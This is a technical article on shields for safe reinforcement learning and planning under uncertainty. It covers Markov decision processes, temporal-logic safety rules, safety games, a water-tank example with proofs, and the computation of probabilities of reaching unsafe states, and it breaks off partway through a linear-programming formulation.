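# Shields for planning under uncertainty: formal safety specifications, reachability analysis and guarantees

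## What a shield is and what it needs to know

A shield is a component that checks a software agent's decisions and blocks or replaces those that would break a formally stated safety rule. The agent may be a planning program or a reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers compute the shield from a mathematical model of the agent's environment, so it can block a dangerous action before anyone has tried it. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. Researchers have since extended it to environments where actions have random outcomes.

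### A robot in a factory

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a factory in which a service robot drives between machines to inspect those with faults. Transporters carry parts along the same corridors, and the robot cannot know for certain where they will turn next. Some corridors are too narrow for two vehicles to pass, so a robot that enters one at the wrong moment may meet a transporter head-on.

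The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). A state of the MDP describes the position of the robot, the position of every transporter, and whose turn it is to move at a given moment. In each state the robot has a set of actions, such as entering the east corridor or the north one. Each action determines a probability distribution over next states, and the transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Suppose the robot stands at a junction, a transporter stands at the far end of the east corridor, and transporters at that spot turn into the corridor one time in ten. The action "east" then leads with probability 0.1 to a state in which both vehicles are in the corridor, and with probability 0.9 to a state in which only the robot is. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the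 action, not on how the robot got there.

A path is the record of a run, s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ and so on, in which every step has a positive probability. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a distribution over actions, based on the path so far. In many states there is nothing to pick. A robot halfway down a corridor, for example, just drives on. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same factory example, therefore singles out decision states, such as arrivals at a junction, and the policy only has to choose in those states. Once the policy is fixed, chance alone determines the rest, so the probability of a head-on meeting is a definite number.

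The robot's designer expresses its work as a reward, a number for each step, for example plus ten for an inspection and minus one for each minute of driving. The agent tries to maximize the expected total. A safety specification instead sorts paths into permitted and forbidden ones, and no number of inspections makes a forbidden path permitted. For the factory, the rule could be that the robot and a transporter never occupy the same narrow corridor. A state in which they do is an unsafe state.

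A rule counts as a safety specification only if every violation shows after finitely many steps. "The robot reaches the machine within 30 minutes" qualifies because any failure is clear after 30 minutes. If the rule said "eventually" instead, it would not qualify, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet might still do so. Researchers usually write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and often attach a probability. Jansen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi whose chance of colliding with another car may be at most 0.5 percent.

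### Two places for the shield

Without a shield, the agent observes the state and picks an action, the environment responds with a new state and a reward, and the loop repeats. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe two places in this loop where a shield can be added.

A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses. At the junction, it reads the current state, removes "east" from the list of actions and passes the rest to the agent, which can choose any of them. A post-shield acts after the agent chooses. If the agent picks "east", the post-shield checks this action against the current state and sends "north" to the environment instead. If the agent picks "north", the post-shield passes it on unchanged.

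The more convenient placement depends on the agent. According to an October 2025 review article, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a pre-shield is easy to add to several common learning algorithms because they have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but it can be hard to add to others. A post-shield requires less of the agent, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it works even with an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

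A post-shield complicates learning, however, because the reward may come from a different action than the one the agent chose. If the agent chooses "east" and the shield sends the robot north, the reward is for "north", and the learning algorithm needs a rule for updating "east". Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options. The algorithm can assign a punishment to "east", so that the agent tends to stop choosing it, or it can credit "east" with the reward for "north", in which case the agent may keep choosing "east" indefinitely. Either way, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the finished policy may still choose unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one, so the correction stays closer to the agent's original choice.

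The two placements are mathematically nearly interchangeable. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, which may be a distribution over actions, and returns the choice that the environment carries out. A post-shield becomes a pre-shield if it instead offers the agent exactly those choices that it would leave unchanged. A pre-shield becomes a post-shield if it lets through the choices it would have offered and replaces any other with a choice among the safest actions, those after which the lowest achievable risk is still achievable. Placement therefore matters a good deal for learning and engineering, but much less for what one can prove.

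### Three inputs

Every construction of a shield needs a model of whatever matters for safety, a safety specification, and an acceptable risk.

The model can leave out most of the factory. Whether a machine still awaits inspection affects the robot's reward but not whether two vehicles meet in a corridor. For a robot and two transporters with 50 possible positions each, recording the positions and whose turn it is gives 50³ × 3 = 375,000 states. Also recording the status of 20 machines would multiply this by 2²⁰, to about 393 billion. Jansen and colleagues report that the safety-relevant models in their experiments were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones. This reduction makes an exact safety analysis possible in cases where nobody could compute the best policy for the whole job.

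Someone also has to supply the probabilities. Jansen and colleagues observed the other agents in small layouts, counted how often they took each route depending on roughly where the controlled agent was (near or far, north or south), and divided each count by the total. If a transporter turned into the east corridor 4 times out of 40, the estimated probability of that turn would be 0.1. Such an estimate has a statistical error, which carries over to the shield. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider this the main gap in earlier work, because shields typically assume that the safety-relevant probabilities are known, and in practice they seldom are.

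An absolute shield sets the acceptable risk at zero, allowing no positive probability of a violation. In a factory where a transporter might appear anywhere, such a shield could leave the robot with no permitted move. The alternative is a safety threshold ν, the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the start. The designer has to choose this number because neither the model nor the rule implies it. If the requirement is so strict that no safe action exists, then no shield exists either, and the only advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is to lower the requirement where possible.

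### What "correct by construction" means

Papers on shielding describe shields as correct by construction, meaning that a proof covers every shield the algorithm can produce, so nobody has to verify the shield for this particular factory separately. In its strongest form, the theorem is that for every policy whose choices the shield filters, the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the model is at most ν.

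Shields are appealing because the theorem holds for every policy, even if the agent is a half-trained neural network or a planner with a bug in it. Hardly any other kind of proof is available in advance for a learning agent. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) observe in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that nobody can verify such an agent beforehand, even if it happens to be safe, because nobody knows how it will behave.

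A shield's guarantee holds only in the model. Alshiekh and colleagues, whose shields tolerate no risk, use a model that describes which observations can follow which actions. They prove that the shielded agent can break the rule only after the environment has done something that the model excludes. If the map shows a solid wall but someone has cut a gate into it, a transporter may come through the gate, and the theorem does not cover what happens then. The theorem does not cover perception either, so even a shield that keeps a drone out of every state the model labels a collision cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building.

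Some shields have weaker guarantees than the theorem above. Heck and colleagues note that the standard shields for random outcomes block individual risky actions but do not keep the overall probability of a violation below a chosen threshold.

### Penalties and tests

If a designer instead subtracts points for each violation and leaves the agent to learn to avoid them, the agent will still risk a violation whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose the east corridor saves the robot ten points' worth of driving but leads to a head-on meeting with a transporter with probability 0.1. With a penalty of 50 points, the expected loss is 5, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the corridor every time. With a penalty of 200, the expected loss is 20, and the agent stays out. To choose a penalty that keeps the risk below a given limit, the designer must already know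 the risks. The agent also has to meet transporters head-on to learn how likely such meetings are.

More refined methods, called Lagrangian methods, adjust the penalty during learning until violations fall within a limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues grant that these methods often work well, but the methods cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time, and the agent knows least early in training, when it explores.

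Small experiments support this. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot on a nine-by-nine grid to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A shielded robot reached the top reward, as did an unshielded one with the ordinary penalty, but an unshielded robot with a large penalty never did. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards during training. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a delivery drone had to avoid a second drone. The unshielded agent eventually learned to do so and earned a similar reward, but it broke the rule repeatedly while learning. The shielded agent never broke the rule and learned in a fraction of the time.

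So penalties can produce a careful agent, but they cannot make the learning period safe. The comparison also somewhat favors the shields, because the shield on the nine-by-nine grid came from a precise model of the environment that the unshielded learner did not have. Without such a model, designers can still use a penalty but cannot build a shield.

Testing a finished policy has a different weakness, which is that it can reveal failures but passing every test does not prove that there are none. Suppose the robot completes 300 trial runs without a violation. A policy that fails in one run out of a hundred would pass this test with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and one that fails in one run out of a thousand would pass it about three times in four. The results also apply only to the policy tested, so the tests have to be repeated if the agent keeps learning.

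### From circuits to learning agents

Runtime enforcement, or correcting a program while it runs, is older than shields. Earlier methods halted a program that was about to break a rule, or delayed its actions until they were shown to be harmless. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted to protect hardware, which must produce an output at every step and so can neither stop nor wait. Their example is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may respond to sensors, pedestrians' buttons and the weather, and so become too complex to verify. The critical rules are short: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red before green switches from one road to the other. Bloem and colleagues computed a small circuit from the rules alone and attached it to the controller's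 output.

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in a paper posted in 2017 and published in 2018. They still treated safety as all or nothing. Jansen and colleagues added probabilities in 2018, arguing that complete safety is often impossible and that an agent barred from every risk may learn little about its environment.

A shield that held both traffic lights at red for ever would satisfy all three rules. Bloem and colleagues excluded it with a second requirement, minimum interference, which lets the shield change the controller's output only when necessary, and then as little as possible. Both requirements carry over to random outcomes. The shielded system is safe if every policy stays within the safety threshold once the shield has filtered it. Minimum interference becomes a matter of permissiveness, which is how many policies or actions the shield lets through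 unchanged. A shield that kept the service robot at its dock, well away from the corridors, would be perfectly safe but would let very few policies or actions through unchanged.

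## Shields that allow no violation at all

When the acceptable risk is zero, a shield can be both safe and minimally interfering. A policy filtered by the shield never breaks the rule in the model, and the shield blocks an action only if every correct shield would have to. Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to build such a shield for learning agents. The designer writes the rule in a formal logic and translates it into a small automaton that tracks the run. An algorithm then combines the automaton with a model of the environment and searches for states from which no choice of actions is certain to prevent a violation.

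### Rules in temporal logic

Such rules are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues still describe as common in shielding in 2026. LTL treats a run as an infinite sequence of steps. At each step, basic statements called propositions are true or false. The bomb rule from the nine-by-nine grid, which allows at most two consecutive steps on a bomb, needs only one proposition, b, which is true whenever the robot stands on a bomb.

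LTL has the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), plus four operators about time:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first step. In LTL, the bomb rule becomes G ¬(b ∧ Xb ∧ XXb), which means that the robot is never on a bomb for three steps in a row. An LTL formula is true or false of a single run, so it cannot contain a limit on a probability. Rules with probabilities nested inside them need a richer logic and a different kind of shield.

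Shields handle only the safety rules of LTL. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) gives the exact definition. A finite sequence is a bad prefix for a rule if every infinite run that starts with it breaks the rule, and the rule is a safety rule if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix. For the bomb rule, the bad prefixes are the finite sequences in which b is true three times in a row. The formula "F home" has no bad prefix, so it is not a safety rule. Neither is p U q, because a run in which p holds forever and q never does breaks the rule, but the violation does not become certain at any step.

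Most safety rules can be recognised from the way they are written. A formula is a safety rule if it contains no "eventually" and no "until" once every "not" has been moved inwards to stand directly in front of a proposition. It may still contain "next", "always" and a weaker relative of "until" called "release", which requires q to hold up to and including the first step at which p holds, or for ever if p never does. The bomb rule passes this test when written as G(¬b ∨ X¬b ∨ XX¬b). *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) proves that every safety rule expressible in LTL can be written in this restricted form.

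Safety specifications can also include deadlines, since a chain of "next" operators can express "within ten steps". *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) uses several deadlines for a surveillance drone. For instance, the drone had to leave a restricted zone within two steps, and once its battery was low, it had to reach its landing site within ten.

Without a deadline, it is unclear when a shield should step in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the rule only requires the drone to arrive eventually, any intervention may be premature, because the agent might have flown there by itself a little later. A shield can still keep the drone from draining its battery too far from the destination, which would make arrival impossible.

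### From the rule to a set of unsafe states

A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that tracks the run with just enough memory to detect a violation. It has a set of states Q, a start state q₀, a transition function δ and a set F of safe states. At each step it reads which propositions are true and moves to its next state according to δ. The run satisfies the rule if and only if the automaton never leaves F.

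For the bomb rule, the automaton only has to count the consecutive steps that the robot has spent on a bomb. Its safe states are 0, 1 and 2. A step on a bomb raises the count by one, a step anywhere else resets it to 0, and a third consecutive step on a bomb leads to an error state that the automaton never leaves. Known algorithms produce such an automaton for any safety rule in LTL, although in the worst case its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. When there are several rules, as with the drone, Humphrey and colleagues build one automaton per rule and run them side by side as a single larger automaton.

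An automaton may detect a violation late. For example, a specification might require that a red and a green lamp are never lit together, and that both are lit one step after an alarm. An alarm is already a bad prefix, because every continuation breaks one of the two requirements, but a simple automaton might enter its error state only one step later. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* calls an automaton tight if it accepts every bad prefix and fine if it accepts at least one for each violating run. A fine automaton is enough for a shield, because the game described below also finds the states where an error has not yet occurred but is unavoidable.

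A set of forbidden cells cannot express the bomb rule, because a robot on a bomb has to leave at once if it has been there for two steps, but not if it has just arrived. The model and the automaton are therefore combined into a product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. When the agent takes action a, the model state changes to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and δ determines the next automaton state from q and the propositions that are true in s′. A pair is unsafe if q is the error state. The nine-by-nine grid gives at most 81 × 3 = 243 safe pairs, and all the unsafe pairs can be merged into a single state.

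In the product, a run breaks the rule exactly when it reaches an unsafe state. Könighofer and colleagues note in their survey that some work on shielding covers only invariants, which are rules about single states such as "two robots should never collide", while other work covers the full safety fragment. The product turns any rule in that fragment into an invariant, but it has a larger state space.

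### The safety game

A shield must block not only the actions that lead directly into an unsafe state, but also earlier actions after which a violation can no longer be prevented. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car driving towards a cliff, which must brake long before the edge. Könighofer and colleagues criticise classical runtime enforcement because it usually changes a system's behaviour only when the recorded run is about to break the rule, which may be too late for a learning agent in a physical environment. Humphrey and colleagues therefore count an output as wrong if the environment can force a violation after it, even if the rule still holds at that moment.

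To find these points of no return, the algorithm treats the product as a game between two players. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. The agent wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. The states from which the agent can win against every possible sequence of outcomes form the winning region, and the algorithm finds them by elimination:

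W₀ = all safe states of the product

Wᵢ₊₁ = all states in Wᵢ that have at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in Wᵢ

The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing, and the remaining set W is the winning region. Every earlier round removes at least one state, so there are at most as many rounds as states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an equivalent version that works backwards from the unsafe states and takes time linear in the size of the game graph.

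Suppose a dead-end passage off a clear cell consists of two bomb cells, first B and then D, and the robot has to move at every step. Entering B makes the count 1, and going on to D makes it 2. From D the robot can only go back to B, which would be its third consecutive bomb step. The first round therefore removes the state "at D with count 2". It keeps the state "at B with count 1", because the robot can turn back to the clear cell. The resulting shield lets the robot enter B but not D.

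Now suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip, and it stays where it is. At B with count 2, the robot may slip while trying to leave, which would be its third step on a bomb, so the first round removes this state as well. At B with count 1, going on may lead to D with count 2, and turning back may lead to B with count 2 if the wheels slip. Both states have already been removed, so the second round removes "at B with count 1". The shield now blocks entry to the passage altogether.

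Once W is known, the shield allows in each state exactly the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in W. If the start state is not in W, no absolute shield exists.

### Working the water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues demonstrate the method on a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and while it is closed nothing does. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear on the valve, every new setting has to last at least three seconds. Within these limits the agent should save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The rule in LTL is

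G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The last two parts require that if the valve changes its setting at the next step, it keeps the new setting for the two steps after that. The specification automaton has six safe states. Two stand for a valve that has kept its setting long enough to switch, one for open and one for closed. The other four stand for a valve that has been open for one or two seconds, or closed for one or two seconds.

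The range of the inflow is given, but not the probability of any particular inflow. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore base the game on an abstraction of the MDP rather than the MDP itself. The abstraction is a second automaton that accepts every sequence of actions and observations the real process can produce, and possibly some it cannot. Their abstraction of the tank has 100 states, one for each one-litre band of the water level. Each second, the level can stay in its band or fall by one band if the valve is closed, and stay or rise by up to two bands if it is open. An abstraction can be finite even if the real process has infinitely many states, as a tank with a continuous water level does.

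Six specification states times 100 bands gives 600 game states, and two more bring the total to 602. One is an error state for all violations. The other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state, is for everything the abstraction rules out, such as a rising level while the valve is closed. The paradise state counts as a win for the agent. Otherwise, the environment could win by making a physically impossible move, and the algorithm might find no safe action anywhere.

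Most of the 602 states are winning, but a few are not, including some near the bottom of the tank. If the valve has been closed for two seconds and the level is between 1 and 2 litres, the valve has to stay closed for a third second, during which the level may fall below 1 litre. The specification automaton counts this as running dry, so the first round removes the state. The second round removes the state before it, in which the valve has been closed for one second and the level is between 2 and 3 litres. If the valve has been open long enough to switch and the level is between 3 and 4 litres, the state is still winning because the agent can leave the valve open. The shield blocks "close" there and permits it again once the level reaches 4 litres.

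Near the top, opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which raises the level by 6 litres if 2 litres per second flow in and nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, the highest that the specification automaton accepts, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. A valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open up to 97 litres, since the agent can close it a second later, after at most 2 more litres have flowed in. The numbers 4 and 93 follow from the rule and the flow rates, so no designer had to work them out.

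### Proofs of the two guarantees

The first guarantee is correctness. The run starts in W. Every state in W has at least one action whose possible outcomes are all in W, because otherwise the last round would have removed the state. The shield allows only such actions, so the agent always has an allowed action, and the next state is in W whatever the agent chooses and whatever the environment does. By induction, the run never leaves W. Since W contains no unsafe state, the run never breaks the rule.

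The second guarantee is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it would make the shield fail in at least one environment it was supposed to cover. Suppose the shield blocks action a in some state. Then a has a possible outcome outside W, which the algorithm removed in some round k. From there, every action has a possible outcome that is unsafe or was removed in an earlier round, so the environment can force a violation within k steps. The designer knows the environment only through the abstraction, so the shield has to cover every environment that fits it. One such environment is an MDP in which all permitted outcomes of an action are equally likely. If no action has more than n outcomes, the rule is broken in this MDP with probability at least (1/n)ᵏ once the removed state has been reached, no matter what the agent does or a shield blocks from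 then on. In the tank, if the valve is closed at between 3 and 4 litres, the level can fall by one band in each of the next three seconds, each time with probability 1/2, so the tank would run dry with probability 1/8.

Both proofs rely on the abstraction. If it omits something the real process can do, the shield loses its correctness guarantee. Suppose the inflow can reach 3 litres per second. Opening the valve at 93 litres could then raise the level by 9 litres and overflow the tank. The observed level would rise faster than the abstraction permits, so the game would enter the paradise state, and the theorem would guarantee nothing from then on. If the abstraction instead allows more than the real process can do, the tank stays safe but the agent loses some freedom. For example, if the designer had assumed an inflow of up to 4 litres per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve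 above 87 litres. Interference is therefore minimal only relative to the abstraction, and a shield can still block actions that are harmless in the real tank.

A careful designer will therefore make the model allow too much environment behaviour rather than too little. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment, because without a model there is no way to know which actions are allowed.

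### Why only possibility matters

The algorithm used only whether a slip or a high inflow was possible, not how probable it was. This is exact when the acceptable risk is zero. The probability of a finite path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, including the policy's random choices, so it is positive whenever every step is possible. A policy therefore has zero probability of a violation exactly when it has no possible path to an unsafe state. Changing a slip probability from 0.1 to 0.000001 leaves the same paths possible, so it changes neither the winning region nor the shield.

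The argument depends on the rules being safety rules, whose violations show after finitely many steps. For such a rule, a violation has probability zero only if it is impossible. The same does not hold for a rule that a robot must eventually get through a blocked corridor that clears with probability 0.1 each minute. The corridor could stay blocked forever, even though the probability of this is the limit of 0.9ⁿ as n grows, which is zero.

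The minimal risk V_min(s) of a state s in an MDP is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from s. If the game has exactly the same transitions as the MDP, its winning region is the set of states with V_min(s) = 0. A state removed in round k has a minimal risk of at least pᵏ, where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the model. The agent can avoid a violation for ever from any state that is never removed.

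Heck and colleagues restate both guarantees in these terms. At threshold ν = 0, their shield allows only the safest actions, those that keep the minimal risk achievable. In a state with a minimal risk of zero, these are exactly the actions that stay in the winning region. The shield makes every policy safe and leaves already safe policies unchanged, including those that are randomized or depend on the whole history. If a policy assigns probability 0.5 to "east", 0.3 to "north" and 0.2 to "west", and only "east" is not among the safest actions, the shield removes "east" and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. For thresholds strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can give both guarantees in every MDP.

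### Learning behind a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a learning algorithm proven to converge on every MDP still converges when a fixed shield is added, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. A pre-shield removes some actions and leaves the dynamics otherwise unchanged, while a post-shield gives each blocked action the effect of its replacement.

The argument requires two conditions. First, the shield must replace blocked actions by a fixed rule. If the agent proposes only blocked actions, the shield may pick an allowed one at random, but the distribution may depend only on the current state and the proposal, and must not change over time. Second, the agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. Otherwise a robot on a bomb would find the same action sometimes available and sometimes blocked for no visible reason, and the process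 would no longer be Markov from its point of view. The second condition holds automatically if the safety specification is an invariant and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction, because there is then nothing extra to observe.

The learner converges to a best policy among those the shield permits. If a riskier policy would earn more, the shielded agent ends up with a lower reward. Adding a shield also does not provide a convergence proof for an algorithm that has none on ordinary MDPs.

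Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in several small simulations, and computed each shield within seconds on a desktop computer:

| Experiment | What the shield prevents | Time to compute it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | Hitting walls; more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Only unshielded robots received negative rewards |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | Hitting walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | Only a shielded robot that ranked three actions, with no penalty for corrections, found the best path |
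| Car driving around a block | Hitting walls | 2 s | The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training; the shielded car never did and learned faster |
| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, switching too early | Under 1 s | All agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |
| Pac-Man-like maze | Colliding with the ghost | Under 7 s | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode on |

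The car experiment shows that a shield may need little information. The car moves 3 pixels per step through an area of 480 by 480 pixels and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees at a time, so it has a very large number of possible positions and headings. The shield's only input is which sides of the car have a wall less than 60 pixels away. In another test, on the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield took the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of rescued divers from the simulator. The shield enforced two rules about when to surface. The agent never broke them, but it scored no better than without the shield, so shielding often speeds up learning but does not always do so.

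These were simulations with known rules. The results confirm that the construction works and requires little computation at this scale. They do not show how hard it would be to obtain a trustworthy abstraction of a real factory or road.

### What zero risk costs

An absolute shield blocks a nearly harmless action just as it blocks a reckless one, because the size of the probability of a violation makes no difference. Suppose the robot's wheels slip once in a hundred steps in the passage with the bombs. A robot that enters B and turns back at once breaks the rule only if it slips twice in a row, which happens in one visit out of ten thousand, but the shield still closes the passage. With one slip in a million steps, the risk per visit would be one in a trillion, and the shield would still close it. If the only route to the robot's goal led through B, the robot could never reach the goal.

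*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which this caution lowered a drone's final reward. The drone had to deliver a package on a grid with buildings, and in each cell the wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5 percent. The shields had a 20-step horizon and allowed a risk of 0, 3 or 5 percent. With no risk allowed, the drone had to fly all the way around a building. With either of the other two shields, it could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more than with the strict shield or no shield.

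Heck and colleagues observe that an absolute shield may block most actions, and that absolute safety is impossible in many settings. Small failure probabilities that are present everywhere are enough to make it impossible. Suppose that at every step, whatever the robot does, a sensor fault leads to a collision with a probability of one in a billion. Every action in every state then has an unsafe outcome, so the first round of the game removes every state, including the start, and leaves no policy for a shield to allow. If the designer left the fault out of the model, the algorithm would return a shield, but its guarantee would not cover sensor faults.

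## Computing the probability of reaching an unsafe state

If a designer accepts some risk, the shield needs the probability of reaching an unsafe state from every state, and after every action it may have to evaluate, rather than only whether a violation is possible.

### Possible states and likely ones

Researchers use "reachability" for two different computations. Forward exploration starts from one state and collects every state that can occur within h steps. The first set, R₀, contains only the starting state, and each set Rᵢ₊₁ contains Rᵢ and every state that an action taken in Rᵢ can lead to with any probability above zero. Backward recursion starts from the unsafe states, whose risk is 1, and computes the risk of every other state from the risks of its successors.

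Suppose a robot at the edge of a busy lane, in state A, can either wait or cross. "Wait" ends in a collision with probability 0.05, because a passing transporter may clip the robot, and otherwise leaves it in A. "Cross" ends in a collision with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes the robot to a parking bay, where it is permanently safe. Forward exploration from A finds all three reachable states (A, the collision and the bay) after one step. Either action can lead to a collision, and forward exploration gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

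The risk of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps depends only on states that can occur within those steps. An algorithm can therefore combine the two computations, exploring forwards to find these states and then working backwards to compute the risk from each one. Control engineers also use "reachability" for computing sets of positions and speeds in a continuous space, but here the set of states is finite.

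### Minimal and maximal risk

The minimal risk V_min, the lowest that any policy can achieve, satisfies one equation per state:

V_min(s) = 1 if s is unsafe

V_min(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′) otherwise, where the sum runs over all next states s′

The sum is the risk of action a, which is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. An action is safest if its risk equals V_min(s). Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the equations for V_max(s), the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state under any policy.

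The minimal risk in the bay is 0, so crossing from A has a risk of 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0 = 0.2. If the robot waits once and then crosses, the risk is 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2 = 0.24, and every further wait adds to it. The minimal risk of A is therefore 0.2, and crossing is the safest action. The maximal risk is 1, because a robot that waits forever survives n steps with probability 0.95ⁿ, which tends to zero. For an agent that randomizes, Heck and colleagues average the actions' risks, weighted by the probability of choosing each action, so tossing a fair coin between waiting (0.24) and crossing (0.2) has a risk of 0.22.

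The two values at the start state s₀ also determine whether a shield is needed and whether it can help. If V_max(s₀) is at most the safety threshold ν, every policy is safe without a shield. If V_min(s₀) is above ν, no policy is safe, and a shield cannot change that. With a threshold of 0.25, the robot in A falls between these cases, so some policies are safe and others are not.

Over an unlimited horizon, a policy can minimize or maximize the probability of reaching an unsafe state without memory or randomness, by always taking the same action in the same state. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011) build their algorithms on this fact in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*.

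### Wait or cross

The risk over a limited number of steps follows from a recursion. Let V⁰(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For each further step,

Vʰ⁺¹(s) = 1 if s is unsafe

Vʰ⁺¹(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vʰ(s′) otherwise

Then Vʰ(s) is exactly the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. After its first action, the agent has h − 1 steps left in whichever state it reaches.

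With one step to go, waiting in A has a risk of 0.05 and crossing a risk of 0.2. With two steps to go, waiting has a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0975, while crossing still has a risk of 0.2, since nothing can happen in the bay. Continuing in the same way gives these values:

| Steps ahead | Risk of waiting now | Risk of crossing now | Minimal risk | Safest first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | wait |
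| 2 | 0.0975 | 0.2 | 0.0975 | wait |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.2 | 0.143 | wait |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.2 | 0.185 | wait |
| 5 | 0.226 | 0.2 | 0.2 | cross |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.2 | cross |
| Unlimited | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.2 | cross |

A robot that waits through all h steps has a risk of 1 − 0.95ʰ. For horizons of up to four steps, this is below 0.2, the risk of crossing at once, so waiting is safer. From five steps on, the accumulated risk of waiting exceeds 0.2, and crossing at once is better.

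Each row is exact for its own horizon, and the safest action depends on the horizon. A robot whose shift ends in four steps should wait, but a robot that recomputes a four-step plan at every step would wait at every step. The best policy for a limited horizon may also need to depend on how many steps remain, even though the best policy for an unlimited horizon does not.

An unlimited horizon can also be too strict. If the one-in-a-billion sensor fault can cause a collision at every step of a run that never ends, the robot eventually collides with probability 1 under any policy. Over a million steps, the probability is only about one in a thousand. A designer can limit the horizon to the length of a mission, or add to the model a state in which the mission is over and the fault can no longer cause harm.

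### Solving the equations

For an unlimited horizon, the equations alone do not determine the risk. A robot in the bay always stays there, so the bay's equation sets its risk equal to itself, which is true for any number. Setting the bay's risk to 0.5 gives A a risk of 0.6, and setting it to 1 gives A a risk of 1. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) stress in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* that assigning 1 to every state is always a solution, and that the true probabilities are the smallest solution.

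To repair the equations for V_min, the algorithm first finds the winning region of the safety game, as for an absolute shield, and sets the risk of every state in that region to 0. Forejt and colleagues note that the equations then have exactly one solution.

The equations for V_max can have more than one solution. Suppose that in another state, B, the robot can stand still without any danger or cross with a risk of 0.2. The maximal risk is 0.2, but the equation x = max(x, 0.2) holds for every x between 0.2 and 1. End components cause this. They are sets of states where an agent can remain forever while moving among all of them. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) describes the usual remedy, which replaces each end component with a single state that has only the actions leading out of it. B then keeps only "cross", so 0.2 is the only solution.

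Linear programming, the optimization of a linear quantity under linear constraints, turns the equations for V_min into the following problem:

maximize the sum of all x_s, subject to

x_s ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_s′ for every action a in every state s that is neither unsafe nor in the winning region

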